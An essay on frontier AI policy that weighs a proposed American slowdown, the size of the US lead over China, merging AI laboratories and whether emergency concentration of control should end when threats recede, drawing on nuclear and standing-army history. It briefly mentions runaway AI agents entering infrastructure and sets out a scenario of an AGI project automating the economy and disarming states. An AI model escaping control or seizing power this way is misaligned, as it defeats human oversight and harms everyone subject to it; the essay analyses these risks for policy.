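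The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that the plan calls for the United States to slow down while widening its lead. The two goals are compatible, since chip controls slow China without speeding up American laboratories, and a wider lead allows a longer delay. Holding China back while asking for its help with safety is harder. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the newspaper says, a state that is behind stops racing to overtake when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Fewer chips could still make its attempt fail, but evidence about accidents like the one at Hugging Face seems more likely to persuade Beijing not to try.

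China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's AI slowdown plan, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state-run China Daily compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The same article said that China and the United States should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. So China's official press rejected a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead, but it did not reject all joint safety work.

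President Trump refused for the opposite reason. He said that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there, and he called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*. Leavy (2026) took his side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Their objection would be decisive against a slowdown without limits, but not against Amodei's proposal, under which the slowdown would last only as long as the lead. If Trump is right that the country is ahead, it has some time in which to slow down. He could fairly ask how much of an uncertain lead anyone should risk. If the best estimate were seven months but the true figure might be three, a cautious government would slow down by less than three.

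Other critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, worries about the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Both objections are reasons to divide the power to set the pace, for instance between a regulator, the courts and independent evaluators. Merging the laboratories would give the same people control of both the pace and the models.

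In November Amodei added proposals for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

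Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. It accepts that some delay probably happened, because the company also reported one in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. A company can hold back and still move faster than it did the year before. But if American officials can't tell how much a company has slowed down, Chinese officials can't either.

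### How large the leads are

Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He says Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. An American company that slows down alone therefore has more to fear from other American companies than from China. A common rule would protect it, but Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination face legal obstacles and would need the government's support.

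The gap between the United States and China is longer. The research institute Epoch AI puts it at about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch combines scores from many tests into one scale and measures how long Chinese models take to reach the best American score, dating each model from its public release. The ChinaTalk article suggests adding about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

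Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also trail the best closed ones. Epoch estimated the average delay at about three months in October 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated it at four to eight months in December 2025. Both figures are now about a year old. The delay matters most for misuse, because a dangerous ability that only a few companies have today may soon be free to download. A country's lead over its main rival does not lengthen that delay if its own companies publish their weights.

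Computing power gives the United States a larger advantage than test scores suggest. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories close about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the computing advantage at nine to one between the two countries, and at about 3.5 to one between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. He thinks the advantage between laboratories might make American research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models.

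These ratios show how a leader could make room for safety. A laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's chips could match the rival's research with about 29 percent of them and use the rest for safety, security and customers. In IFP's estimate, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, which is a little over three months per doubling. If that relationship held, American laboratories that gave up half their computing would lose about three months of lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates a much smaller loss from the rules safety advocates actually propose, which might reduce a tenfold advantage in computing by 1 or 2 percent, to 9.8 at worst.

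An American slowdown might also slow China. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They learn from American models, copy proven methods and buy training material after its price has fallen. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project likewise expects limits on American companies to leave Chinese ones with weaker models to learn from. If each month of American delay slowed China by half a month, a seven-month lead would last through 14 months of delay, twice as long as Amodei's rule implies.

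This effect depends on how companies slow down. If they keep training new models but delay releasing them, Chinese laboratories have less to copy, though the companies still have to control the more capable models in-house. The effect also shrinks if companies get better at preventing distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences last, the American lead should grow, but China will also depend less on American progress, so it will slow down less when American companies do.

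None of these figures measures military power, which also depends on factories, supplies and trained soldiers. Bauschard would ask what one side can do that the other can't stop. An AI that could break into air defences faster than engineers could repair them would matter a great deal, even if it scored only slightly higher on a general test. A seven-month lead in mathematics might not matter at all if armies took three years to adopt either model. Businesses don't always need the best model either. Kumari cites data from the measurement company Larridin suggesting that some Chinese models could handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks, at about a fifth of the cost of American ones.

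### What a lead is worth if a rival can steal it

A lead in capability is only useful if the rival can't quickly take it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the model weights or copy the methods. Forethought expects a merger to make theft harder but also to prompt China to speed up its own programme.

Suppose that a country's separate laboratories have a six-month lead and a 40 percent chance of a theft that would erase it. Their expected lead is 60 percent of six months, or 3.6 months. A merger would lengthen the lead to eight months and cut the chance of theft to 30 percent. If the rival responded by speeding up, it would gain three months.

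| | Lead if no theft occurs | Chance of theft | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate laboratories** | 6 months | 40% | 3.6 months |
| **Merged, rival does not respond** | 8 months | 30% | 5.6 months |
| **Merged, rival gains 3 months** | 5 months | 30% | 3.5 months |
| **Separate, with better security** | 6 months | 30% | 4.2 months |

The merger looks very good if the rival does not respond, but it is slightly worse than doing nothing if the rival does. The two options break even when the rival gains about 2.9 months. The last row assumes that the government can reduce theft by the same amount by protecting the separate laboratories, without alarming the rival. If so, better security alone is better than a merger that provokes a response.

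A longer average lead is not always better, however. Suppose that the country needs four months to make a dangerous system safe. Separate laboratories would have that much time in 60 percent of cases, and the merged project would have it in 70 percent, even after the rival responded. The government should then prefer the merger, even though the merged project's average lead is shorter. If the work took five and a half months, the merged project would never have enough time, while the separate laboratories still would in 60 percent of cases. So a government should estimate how long its safety work will take before it decides how much lead to seek.

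In the example, theft also counts as a total loss, which is too pessimistic for a country with far more chips. A thief who copies a model still needs chips to run it. With Parrack's nine-to-one ratio, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of the same model as China, for research, business or defence. His ratio will hold only as long as export controls do, but chips in a guarded building are much harder to steal than weights.

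### A clear leader, two equals and several rivals

A country with a clear lead has the weakest case for merging its laboratories, because a merger adds time it may not need. If its lead is large enough to overpower every rival, only its own institutions can restrain it, so the larger the lead, the more it matters that several organisations at home hold frontier AI capability. Its best reason to centralise anything is poor security, because it has the most to lose from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so in his view extra time would help only if companies used it for much more ambitious work.

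If two countries are level, neither has a lead to use up, so under Amodei's rule neither could slow down unless the other did. Merging its laboratories might look to each country like the only way to break the tie, but if both merged, they would be equal again and would have lost the separate laboratories that limited their own rulers. Equals therefore have the strongest reason to negotiate. An agreement on speed would be hard to check, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. A mutual promise not to merge laboratories might be easier to monitor, because companies, shareholders and thousands of employees would notice a merger, but it would not stop a government from secretly directing companies that remained separate on paper.

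Restraint is harder with several close rivals because each state has to trust all the others. In the first numerical game, where mutual restraint was worth 4, a state would hold back only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its single rival would too. Suppose it now has four rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to hold back, and one racer is enough to ruin the outcome for those who don't race. The chance that all four hold back is about 66 percent, just below the threshold, so the state would race even though it would hold back against any one of them alone.

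Having several rivals also makes it harder to win. If one state pulls ahead, the others may share chips and research to contain it, much as European states once joined forces against whichever of them grew too strong. A merger could trigger such an alliance. It also protects less against theft when any of four foreign intelligence services might succeed, although smaller services are easier to keep out. In late 2026 the world is some way from having several strong rivals. Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to cause the West to lose its lead. If he is right, the United States is closer to being a clear leader, and its companies face more competition from each other than from abroad.

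### States without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that can train a frontier model. For them, concentration in the United States or China is the threat, whichever wins. They may come to rely on foreign AI for hospitals, banks and armies, and the supplier could then raise its prices, withdraw its service or demand political favours. Kumari warns that if access to chips and models depends on alliances, these countries will live with systems that others designed without consulting them.

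Merging the American laboratories into one state-backed project would leave foreign governments worse off. A government that OpenAI refuses can now try Anthropic or Google. After a merger, it would have only one American seller, and a diplomatic quarrel could end the service. Governments already face this problem with restricted models. A country whose agencies don't qualify for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has to wait for someone else to find and repair the flaws in its software.

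One option is an access agreement, in which a frontier company or its government promises a supply of computing power and models. The buyer can offer electricity, land, money or a large market in return. The supplier will keep its promise only while it has reasons to, so the buyer should want more than a contract. The buyer could insist on data centres on its own soil, copies of models that keep working if relations break down, and advance warning of dangerous capabilities. The supplier will resist handing over copies, because each one is another target for thieves.

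Domestic capacity gives more independence. A country can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1, adapt it to its own languages and laws, and run it on its own computers. Chinese open models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before Kumari's article. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but its developer can stop publishing new ones, as Alibaba did when it kept its latest flagship closed. The country's model would then fall further behind each month, and the country would still need foreign chips. An open model can also contain hidden faults or loyalties that its users lack the skill to find.

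Several countries could pool their resources in a coalition. In February 2025 the European Commission announced 20 billion euros for a few AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Five of these would have half a million chips, while Berg and Ho expect the United States to have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2027. Even if each European chip were as powerful as several H100s, the coalition would be far behind. Its chips might be enough to run and inspect models, and to keep experts who understand them, but probably not to catch up.

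Middle-sized countries have more influence over the supply chain. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which makes much of the memory for AI chips, could together demand access to frontier models, or a say in the rules, in exchange for continued supplies. Threatening to withhold supplies would be risky, since all three rely on the United States for defence, and the threat would be credible only if they acted together. A coalition that built its own frontier laboratory would give its members a supplier they controlled, but it would add another competitor to the race.

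### Projects that rivals share

If the United States and China built frontier AI together, neither would need to fear the other getting it first. They could train the most capable models in one project, share the results and stop the dangerous race between them. Each could also watch the other's engineers, which would solve part of the verification problem.

Each partner could restrain the other if using the most powerful systems required approval from both. Britain and the United States did this with the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in England from 1959 to 1963, which neither country could launch alone. A similar rule could prevent China from using a shared AI against the United States, or the reverse. It would not prevent the two governments from agreeing to use the AI against a third country, or from helping each other silence critics at home. While they compete, people threatened by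 one government can sometimes find help from the other, and each has a reason to expose the other's abuses. A successful partnership would remove that outside check and leave the rest of the world with one seller instead of two.

The partnership might also collapse. Each partner would know the methods and might have a copy of the weights, so whoever left could resume racing from the same point with its own chips. That is safer than a collapse that gave one side everything, but the race would restart with much more capable systems. The partners would have to decide in advance where to locate the chips, who would hold the weights, and what would happen to them after a split.

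A large lead makes sharing harder. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. Under the version Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, the Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. A leader in AI would face the same dispute over whether to hand over its models before or after the inspectors arrived. Two equally matched rivals would each have less to give up, but that alone would not make them trust each other.

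An international project with many members could give countries without laboratories a vote and make it harder for two governments to collude. It would make decisions more slowly, and its director might still control the systems in practice while delegates argued over policy. If it held the world's only frontier AI, no state or company would have a comparable system to resist it with. Its founders could reduce that danger by limiting the project to the most hazardous research and letting independent laboratories keep models that are almost as capable. The members would then have to check those laboratories for secret attempts to overtake the project, so some of the rivalry would remain.

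## Whether the justification ends when the threat recedes

Suppose that a country merges its AI laboratories out of fear of a rival, and that the rival later falls far behind or accepts limits that inspectors can check. According to the receding-threat argument, the country should then undo the merger. The argument has four steps:

1. Concentrated control of frontier AI is dangerous, so it needs a justification.
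2. Only an outside threat can justify it.
3. That threat has receded.
4. Therefore the country should disperse control.

The justification for concentration can end while the threat is still serious. Suppose that concentration halves the risk of foreign domination but adds a 3 percent risk of dictatorship at home, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the foreign risk is 10 percent, concentration removes 5 percentage points of it, which outweighs the added risk at home. If the foreign risk falls to 4 percent, concentration removes only 2 points and does more harm than good. The justification ends once the foreign risk drops below 6 percent, even though a 5 percent risk would still be a serious danger.

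A government can reply that threats sometimes return faster than a country can rebuild its defences. After England made peace with France in 1697, King William III expected another war and wanted to keep his army of about 87,000 men. Parliament distrusted permanent armies and had cut the force in England to 7,000 by 1699. Three years later the two countries were at war again. The risk that a threat will return quickly is a good reason to keep the plans, secure buildings and legal powers needed to merge laboratories at short notice, but a weaker reason to keep the laboratories merged.

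### Madison and Brutus on standing armies

English writers had argued about permanent armies for generations before Americans did. In their 1722 essay *Against Standing Armies*, Trenchard and Gordon recalled that some defenders of William III's army had said protecting liberty was pointless because every government must end sometime. Americans took up the dispute in 1787 and 1788, when they were deciding whether to ratify a constitution that let Congress keep an army in peacetime.

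James Madison, who had done much to draft that constitution, thought such an army could be both dangerous and necessary. In *Federalist, no. 41*, he opposed a ban because no constitution can limit the armies of other nations. He argued that a government facing invasion would break the ban and that each breach would make the next one easier. He wanted the country to work at "diminishing both the necessity and the danger". Like Hamilton, he thought union would reduce the necessity. To reduce the danger, the constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Britain's Parliament voted army money for one year at a time, but only by custom.

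*Brutus 10*, published five days after Madison's essay by an anonymous New York opponent of the constitution, answered arguments from earlier in Madison's series. It accepted that the country needed small frontier garrisons and might have to raise an army when an invasion was imminent. It denied that these needs justified a power to keep any army at any time, arguing that a general conclusion doesn't follow from particular premises. It proposed a clause banning peacetime troops except for guards, garrisons and armies raised against a threatened attack, and requiring two-thirds of Congress to approve any of these exceptions. It also pointed out that Massachusetts had recently raised troops to deal with a rebellion, and that they were to disband automatically after six months.

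Madison was more afraid that the government would break an overly strict rule than that nobody would give back an overly broad power, which was Brutus's greater fear. Brutus's clause ties the power to a threat but lets Congress decide whether a threat exists, so a Congress that wanted an army could claim to see a threat.

Supporters of the constitution also said that a ban on standing armies was unnecessary because American habits were so opposed to them. In *Brutus IX*, Brutus asked why the government should be allowed to keep a peacetime army if everyone agreed that it was an evil. The same question applies to leaders of an AI project who promise to give up their power after an emergency. If they intend to keep that promise, they lose nothing by accepting a law that ends their power when the emergency is over.

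Another opponent of the constitution, in a text reprinted in *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 12* of The Founders' Constitution, had no doubt that Congress would disband its few frontier soldiers "as soon as the danger is over". But he also described the conflict with Native Americans as one that never stopped, so by his own account the danger would never be over. Congress had raised that force in 1784 for a single year, then renewed it, and the army's oldest infantry regiment traces its history to those soldiers. Madison's rule has kept the army dependent on Congress for funding, but Congress has renewed that funding ever since, and the army has not stayed small.

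### What should happen and what will

The claim that a country should end the concentration of power when the threat recedes is a moral one. People who accept concentration as a temporary measure usually also rely on a prediction that it will end, and that prediction can be wrong even if the moral claim is right.

The prediction affects whether the concentration was a good idea in the first place. Suppose a merged project carries a 2 percent risk each year that someone uses it to seize power. The total risk is about 10 percent if the project ends with a five-year emergency, and about 55 percent if it lasts 40 years. Anyone who proposes an emergency merger therefore has to estimate both its annual risk and how long it would last.

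### The bomb after Germany

Fear of a German bomb started the American atomic programme. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by his fellow refugee Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. By 1944 the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were helping to make.

In November 1944 Allied troops captured Strasbourg, and an American intelligence mission called Alsos searched the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The papers showed that Germany had not built a working reactor and was far from building a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later recalled telling an army officer it was good that the United States would not have to use its own bomb. The officer answered that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

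Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, believed that the only good reason to build a bomb was to deter Hitler from using one. When his superior, James Chadwick, told him in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave, and did so on Christmas Eve. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he explained why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work and wanted to put off any debate about its use until after the test. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers.

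The project's leaders had never thought only of Germany. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed the first use of a bomb and favoured a Japanese fleet as the target. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that he had come to regard Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking over. Cost was also a concern. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed.

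None of this proves it was wrong to continue. The United States was still at war with Japan, and someone who expected the bomb to shorten that war had a justification that didn't depend on Germany. But scientists who had joined because of Germany had no say in whether the new reasons were good enough, and few of them knew what Alsos had found.

After the war, Congress took the project away from the army but did not disperse control of it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The government owned all the uranium and plutonium that could sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the plants that could make them. Information about making these materials or using them in weapons was secret as soon as anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. The Act also ended cooperation with Britain, which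 had helped to build the bomb. Congress wrote these controls, its strictest, when no other country had atomic weapons.

Congress loosened the nuclear controls in 1954, even though the threat had grown. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in 1953. A new Act let private companies build and run reactors under licence and see some secret information, and let the government share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Secrecy had become less useful because rivals already knew so much, and Washington wanted American companies to sell reactors abroad before Soviet or British ones did. A government that controlled frontier AI might likewise release methods once its rivals had copied them, and keep the newest ones for itself.

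Thirty-five years after the end of the Soviet Union, the US president can still order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on this power and that polls find most Americans uncomfortable with it. She sees a similar danger in the heads of AI companies, who can decide alone to release a model that might harm millions of people. Russia still has its nuclear missiles, so supporters of the president's power can say the threat has only partly receded.

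### The ratchet effect, and an army that went home

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs describes a ratchet effect in the American government's emergency powers after two world wars and the Depression. Officials give up many of these powers when an emergency ends, but not all, so the next crisis starts from a higher level than the last. Higgs attributes this partly to the people who run the new programmes or benefit from them, and partly to precedent. In March 1933, in peacetime, Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under a law Congress had passed in 1917 to control trade with wartime enemies.

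Emergencies don't explain all the growth of modern government, since voters have also wanted pensions and health care. And some emergency powers do go away. In mid-1945 the United States had about 12 million people in its armed forces, and two years later it had about 1.6 million. Soldiers wanted to go home, their families pressed Congress to release them, and in January 1946 thousands of troops overseas demonstrated against the slow pace. Because the army had shrunk so quickly, the first American units to reach Korea in 1950 were short of men and equipment. Even this demobilisation was incomplete, since the forces in 1947 were still nearly five times as large as in 1939.

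After the same victory, the same country sent most of its soldiers home but kept its bombs. This difference suggests three conditions that make dispersal likely.

| | The wartime army | The atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **People can see that the threat has changed** | Yes. Germany and Japan surrendered in public. | Partly. Few people knew that Germany had no bomb, and Soviet work was secret. |
| **The country can undo the power** | Yes. Soldiers can go back to civilian jobs. | Partly. A country can dismantle bombs, but its scientists still know how to make them. |
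| **Those who judge the threat do not profit from it** | Mostly. Generals had an interest in a large army, but voters with relatives in uniform outweighed them. | Rarely. The officials with the best information often ran the programme. |

South Africa shows that a government can give up even nuclear weapons. It dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left nearby Angola. International inspectors later checked its records and materials. The receding threat was perhaps only one reason, since the country's white rulers may also have wanted to keep the bombs from the black majority government they expected to follow them.

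### Applying the conditions to AI

Alsos could answer the question about Germany because Allied armies had captured the offices that held the papers. Nobody is going to search China's laboratories that way. Finding nothing from a distance is still evidence, but its strength depends on the quality of the search. Suppose officials see a 30 percent chance that a rival has a secret project. If their agencies would detect such a project 80 percent of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 8 percent. If the agencies would detect it only 40 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 20 percent.

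According to *Locked Down*, the American government plans to classify its decisions about which frontier models are a national security concern. Intelligence agencies could then keep insisting that only they know enough to judge the danger, and outsiders couldn't check whether they were right.

AI is also easier to spread than to take back. A court that broke up a merged AI project could give every successor a full copy of the model, whereas it would have to divide an oil company's wells. But if one successor misused its copy, or the foreign threat returned, nobody could be sure of recovering the copies. Deleting the model instead would be hard to verify, since the director could have hidden a copy. The old project would also keep its experienced staff, its unpublished research and any AI that was already helping to develop better models. Chips are the easiest part to disperse, because a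 government can count them and give them to someone else.

A powerful project could deliberately make this harder. *Locked Down* warns that a government with the best models could use them to monitor chips and spot anyone trying to catch up. The printing press gave earlier states no similar way to find other presses.

American history also gives reason to worry about who judges the threat. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The air force, which would operate the missiles built in response, made the highest estimates of the Soviet force. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence put that force at only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

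AI companies and security agencies have similar interests. *Locked Down* describes an executive order that directs the National Security Agency to define which models fall under national security authorities, and lets the government see those models before release. If the agency finds more models dangerous, it gains more authority. Others, such as chip exporters and small developers, have the opposite interest, but they can't see the classified evidence they would need to argue back.

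### Have the talks with China reduced the threat?

In September 2026, the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also planned another meeting of what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

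A hotline between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous mistake. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considers what would happen if runaway AI agents like OpenAI's got into Chinese or American infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. The investor Stephen Wu says in the same article that a hotline's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

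Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi had publicly called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). But the understanding about military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

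The details matter because a person can be "involved" without deciding much. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike would fit Bessent's description. The analyst Kitsch Liao told VOA that unless governments define which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

The talks may have made an accidental war less likely, but they have done little about the threat that supporters of concentration worry about. Neither country has agreed to slow down or to admit inspectors. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened controls on Chinese access to chips. Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

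The improvement may not last, either. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but Trump has only about two years left in office. His party also lost both chambers of Congress in November, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect that to limit what he can deliver. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

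The American lead suggests more strongly than the talks do that the threat is smaller than many people feared. In September, Trump estimated the lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He concluded that the United States should not slow down or open its technology to China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the lead made it easier for him to approve the talks, though Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

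If Trump is right that the United States leads by a year, it has less need of an emergency merger, whatever it decides to share with China. It is hard to say what would count as a reduced threat if a lead that long does not. Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep Chinese developers out, but the United States can do that and still have many developers of its own.

### When victory removes the last rival

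A project that wins the race removes the threat that justified it. It is then at its most powerful, so the justification ends just when other people are least able to make the project give anything up.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide what its AI obeys. If progress then accelerated enough, the project might automate most of the economy, build an army quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It could choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative, and they require progress that is very fast, long-lasting and confined to one project.

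Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get this far, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. No domestic authority has that power over a government project. Foreign countries might still demand a copy of the model by threatening war or withholding parts for chip factories, but they would have to act before the project could ignore them.

Americans faced a smaller version of this problem in 1783. As the war with Britain ended, an anonymous letter urged the army's officers to keep their weapons until Congress treated them fairly. Brutus, writing five years later, thought the country had been lucky to have George Washington in command and would be foolish to expect such a general every time.

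A winner with good intentions could safely be generous, since no rival would be left to take advantage. But it could also claim that the threat had not receded, because somebody might build a competing superintelligence in ten years. If the mere possibility of a rival is enough to justify concentration, no victory could end the justification. The claim might be correct if a second superintelligence would be very dangerous, but it would still be an argument for permanent rule, which people who supported the project as a temporary defence would not have agreed to.

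If this scenario is a serious possibility, Forethought thinks it would be better for several democracies to govern the project together, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. Their agreement would be interim, and they would have to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, so they would have less reason to steal the model or attack.

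Forethought's precedent for the interim agreement is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. When it began in 1964, an American company, Comsat, held 61 percent of it. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes. The United States had good reasons to give up its majority. A satellite network is of little use without ground stations in other countries, and Europe might have built its own network. But a project with superintelligence might not need partners, so the members would have to keep some means of enforcing the agreement, such as control over part of the project's chips.

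### When misuse replaces rivalry

Rivalry between states could also ease while small groups become more dangerous. The justification for concentration would then shift from the threat posed by China to that posed by terrorists and criminals.

The new reason could be strong, since AI might help small groups build weapons that are almost impossible to defend against. The United States and China might even cooperate to keep such AI from everyone else, much as the Cold War superpowers cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

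The threat of misuse may never recede. A rival state can surrender or sign a treaty, but there will always be somebody who would misuse a model. A government that justified its emergency powers by rivalry could therefore keep them indefinitely by citing misuse instead, as the Manhattan Project's leaders shifted their justification from Germany to Japan and the Soviet Union.

Brutus argued that the need for frontier garrisons did not justify every army that Congress might want. By the same reasoning, the need to keep weapon designs from terrorists doesn't justify every form of control over AI. Separate laboratories can each vet their customers and guard their models, so a government that had merged them because of China would have to show that misuse by itself required a merger.

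Nobody might ask for that proof if the controls arrive one at a time. *Locked Down* expects different parts of the government to add restrictions in response to theft, misuse and rivals' copying of American models. It expects officials to go too far and then retreat under criticism, leaving part of each restriction in place. In one case, the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that took the model off the market, and accepted its release only after long negotiations about its safeguards. Each decision may be sensible on its own, so somebody has to review them together.

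Some misuse threats do shrink, and reviewers can check whether they have. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less dangerous once companies have repaired those flaws, and the government can then relax its restrictions on that ability. But it might need to restrict help with pathogens for much longer. Reviewing each ability separately would keep a lasting danger in biology from justifying permanent restrictions on everything else.

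### Fixing the end in advance

Lawmakers can set limits before anyone knows who will later want to remove them. The simplest limit is an expiry date. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent, and the other two lapsed in 2020 after several extensions. Most of the powers lasted, but Congress had to vote to keep them.

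It matters who has to act to keep a power in force. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors have kept it going for more than 45 years because renewal takes only a signature. Brutus's two-thirds rule would be much harder to satisfy. Repeated votes can end a power even when each one is likely to pass. If a merged project needed renewal every two years and had a 90 percent chance each time, it would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting 20 years. That figure assumes independent votes, which they would not be in practice, since members who have renewed a power nine times may do it a tenth time out of habit.

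An expiry date also needs a means of enforcement, in case the project ignores the vote. Madison relied on control of funding, but a successful AI project might earn its own money. A government could instead let several companies keep ownership of the chips and rent them to the project for two years at a time. The companies could then take back their chips when the project's authority expired. They would still need courts and police willing to help, and the plan would fail if the project already had the power to overrule them.

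Outside assessments could reduce the influence of people who benefit from the threat. *Locked Down* points to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can demand evidence but doesn't regulate the industry. A similar body for AI couldn't gain licensing powers by exaggerating a danger. It would need access to both American models and intelligence about rivals to judge whether the threat had receded.

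But outsiders can be more alarmed than officials. In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, review its evidence on Soviet forces. The panel's members already thought the agency was too relaxed, and they reached more alarming conclusions, many of which turned out to be wrong. When they found no proof that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines, they suggested that it might have deployed one in secret. A good panel would include people with interests on both sides of the question, and would publish its past predictions so that others could check them.

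A duty to share access would help others resist a project that refused to shrink. If Congress, the courts and independent laboratories had used comparable AI from the beginning, they would have the staff and experience to manage without the project. The duty has to start early, even though sharing access adds to the risk of theft, because a promise to share after victory depends on the winner's goodwill.

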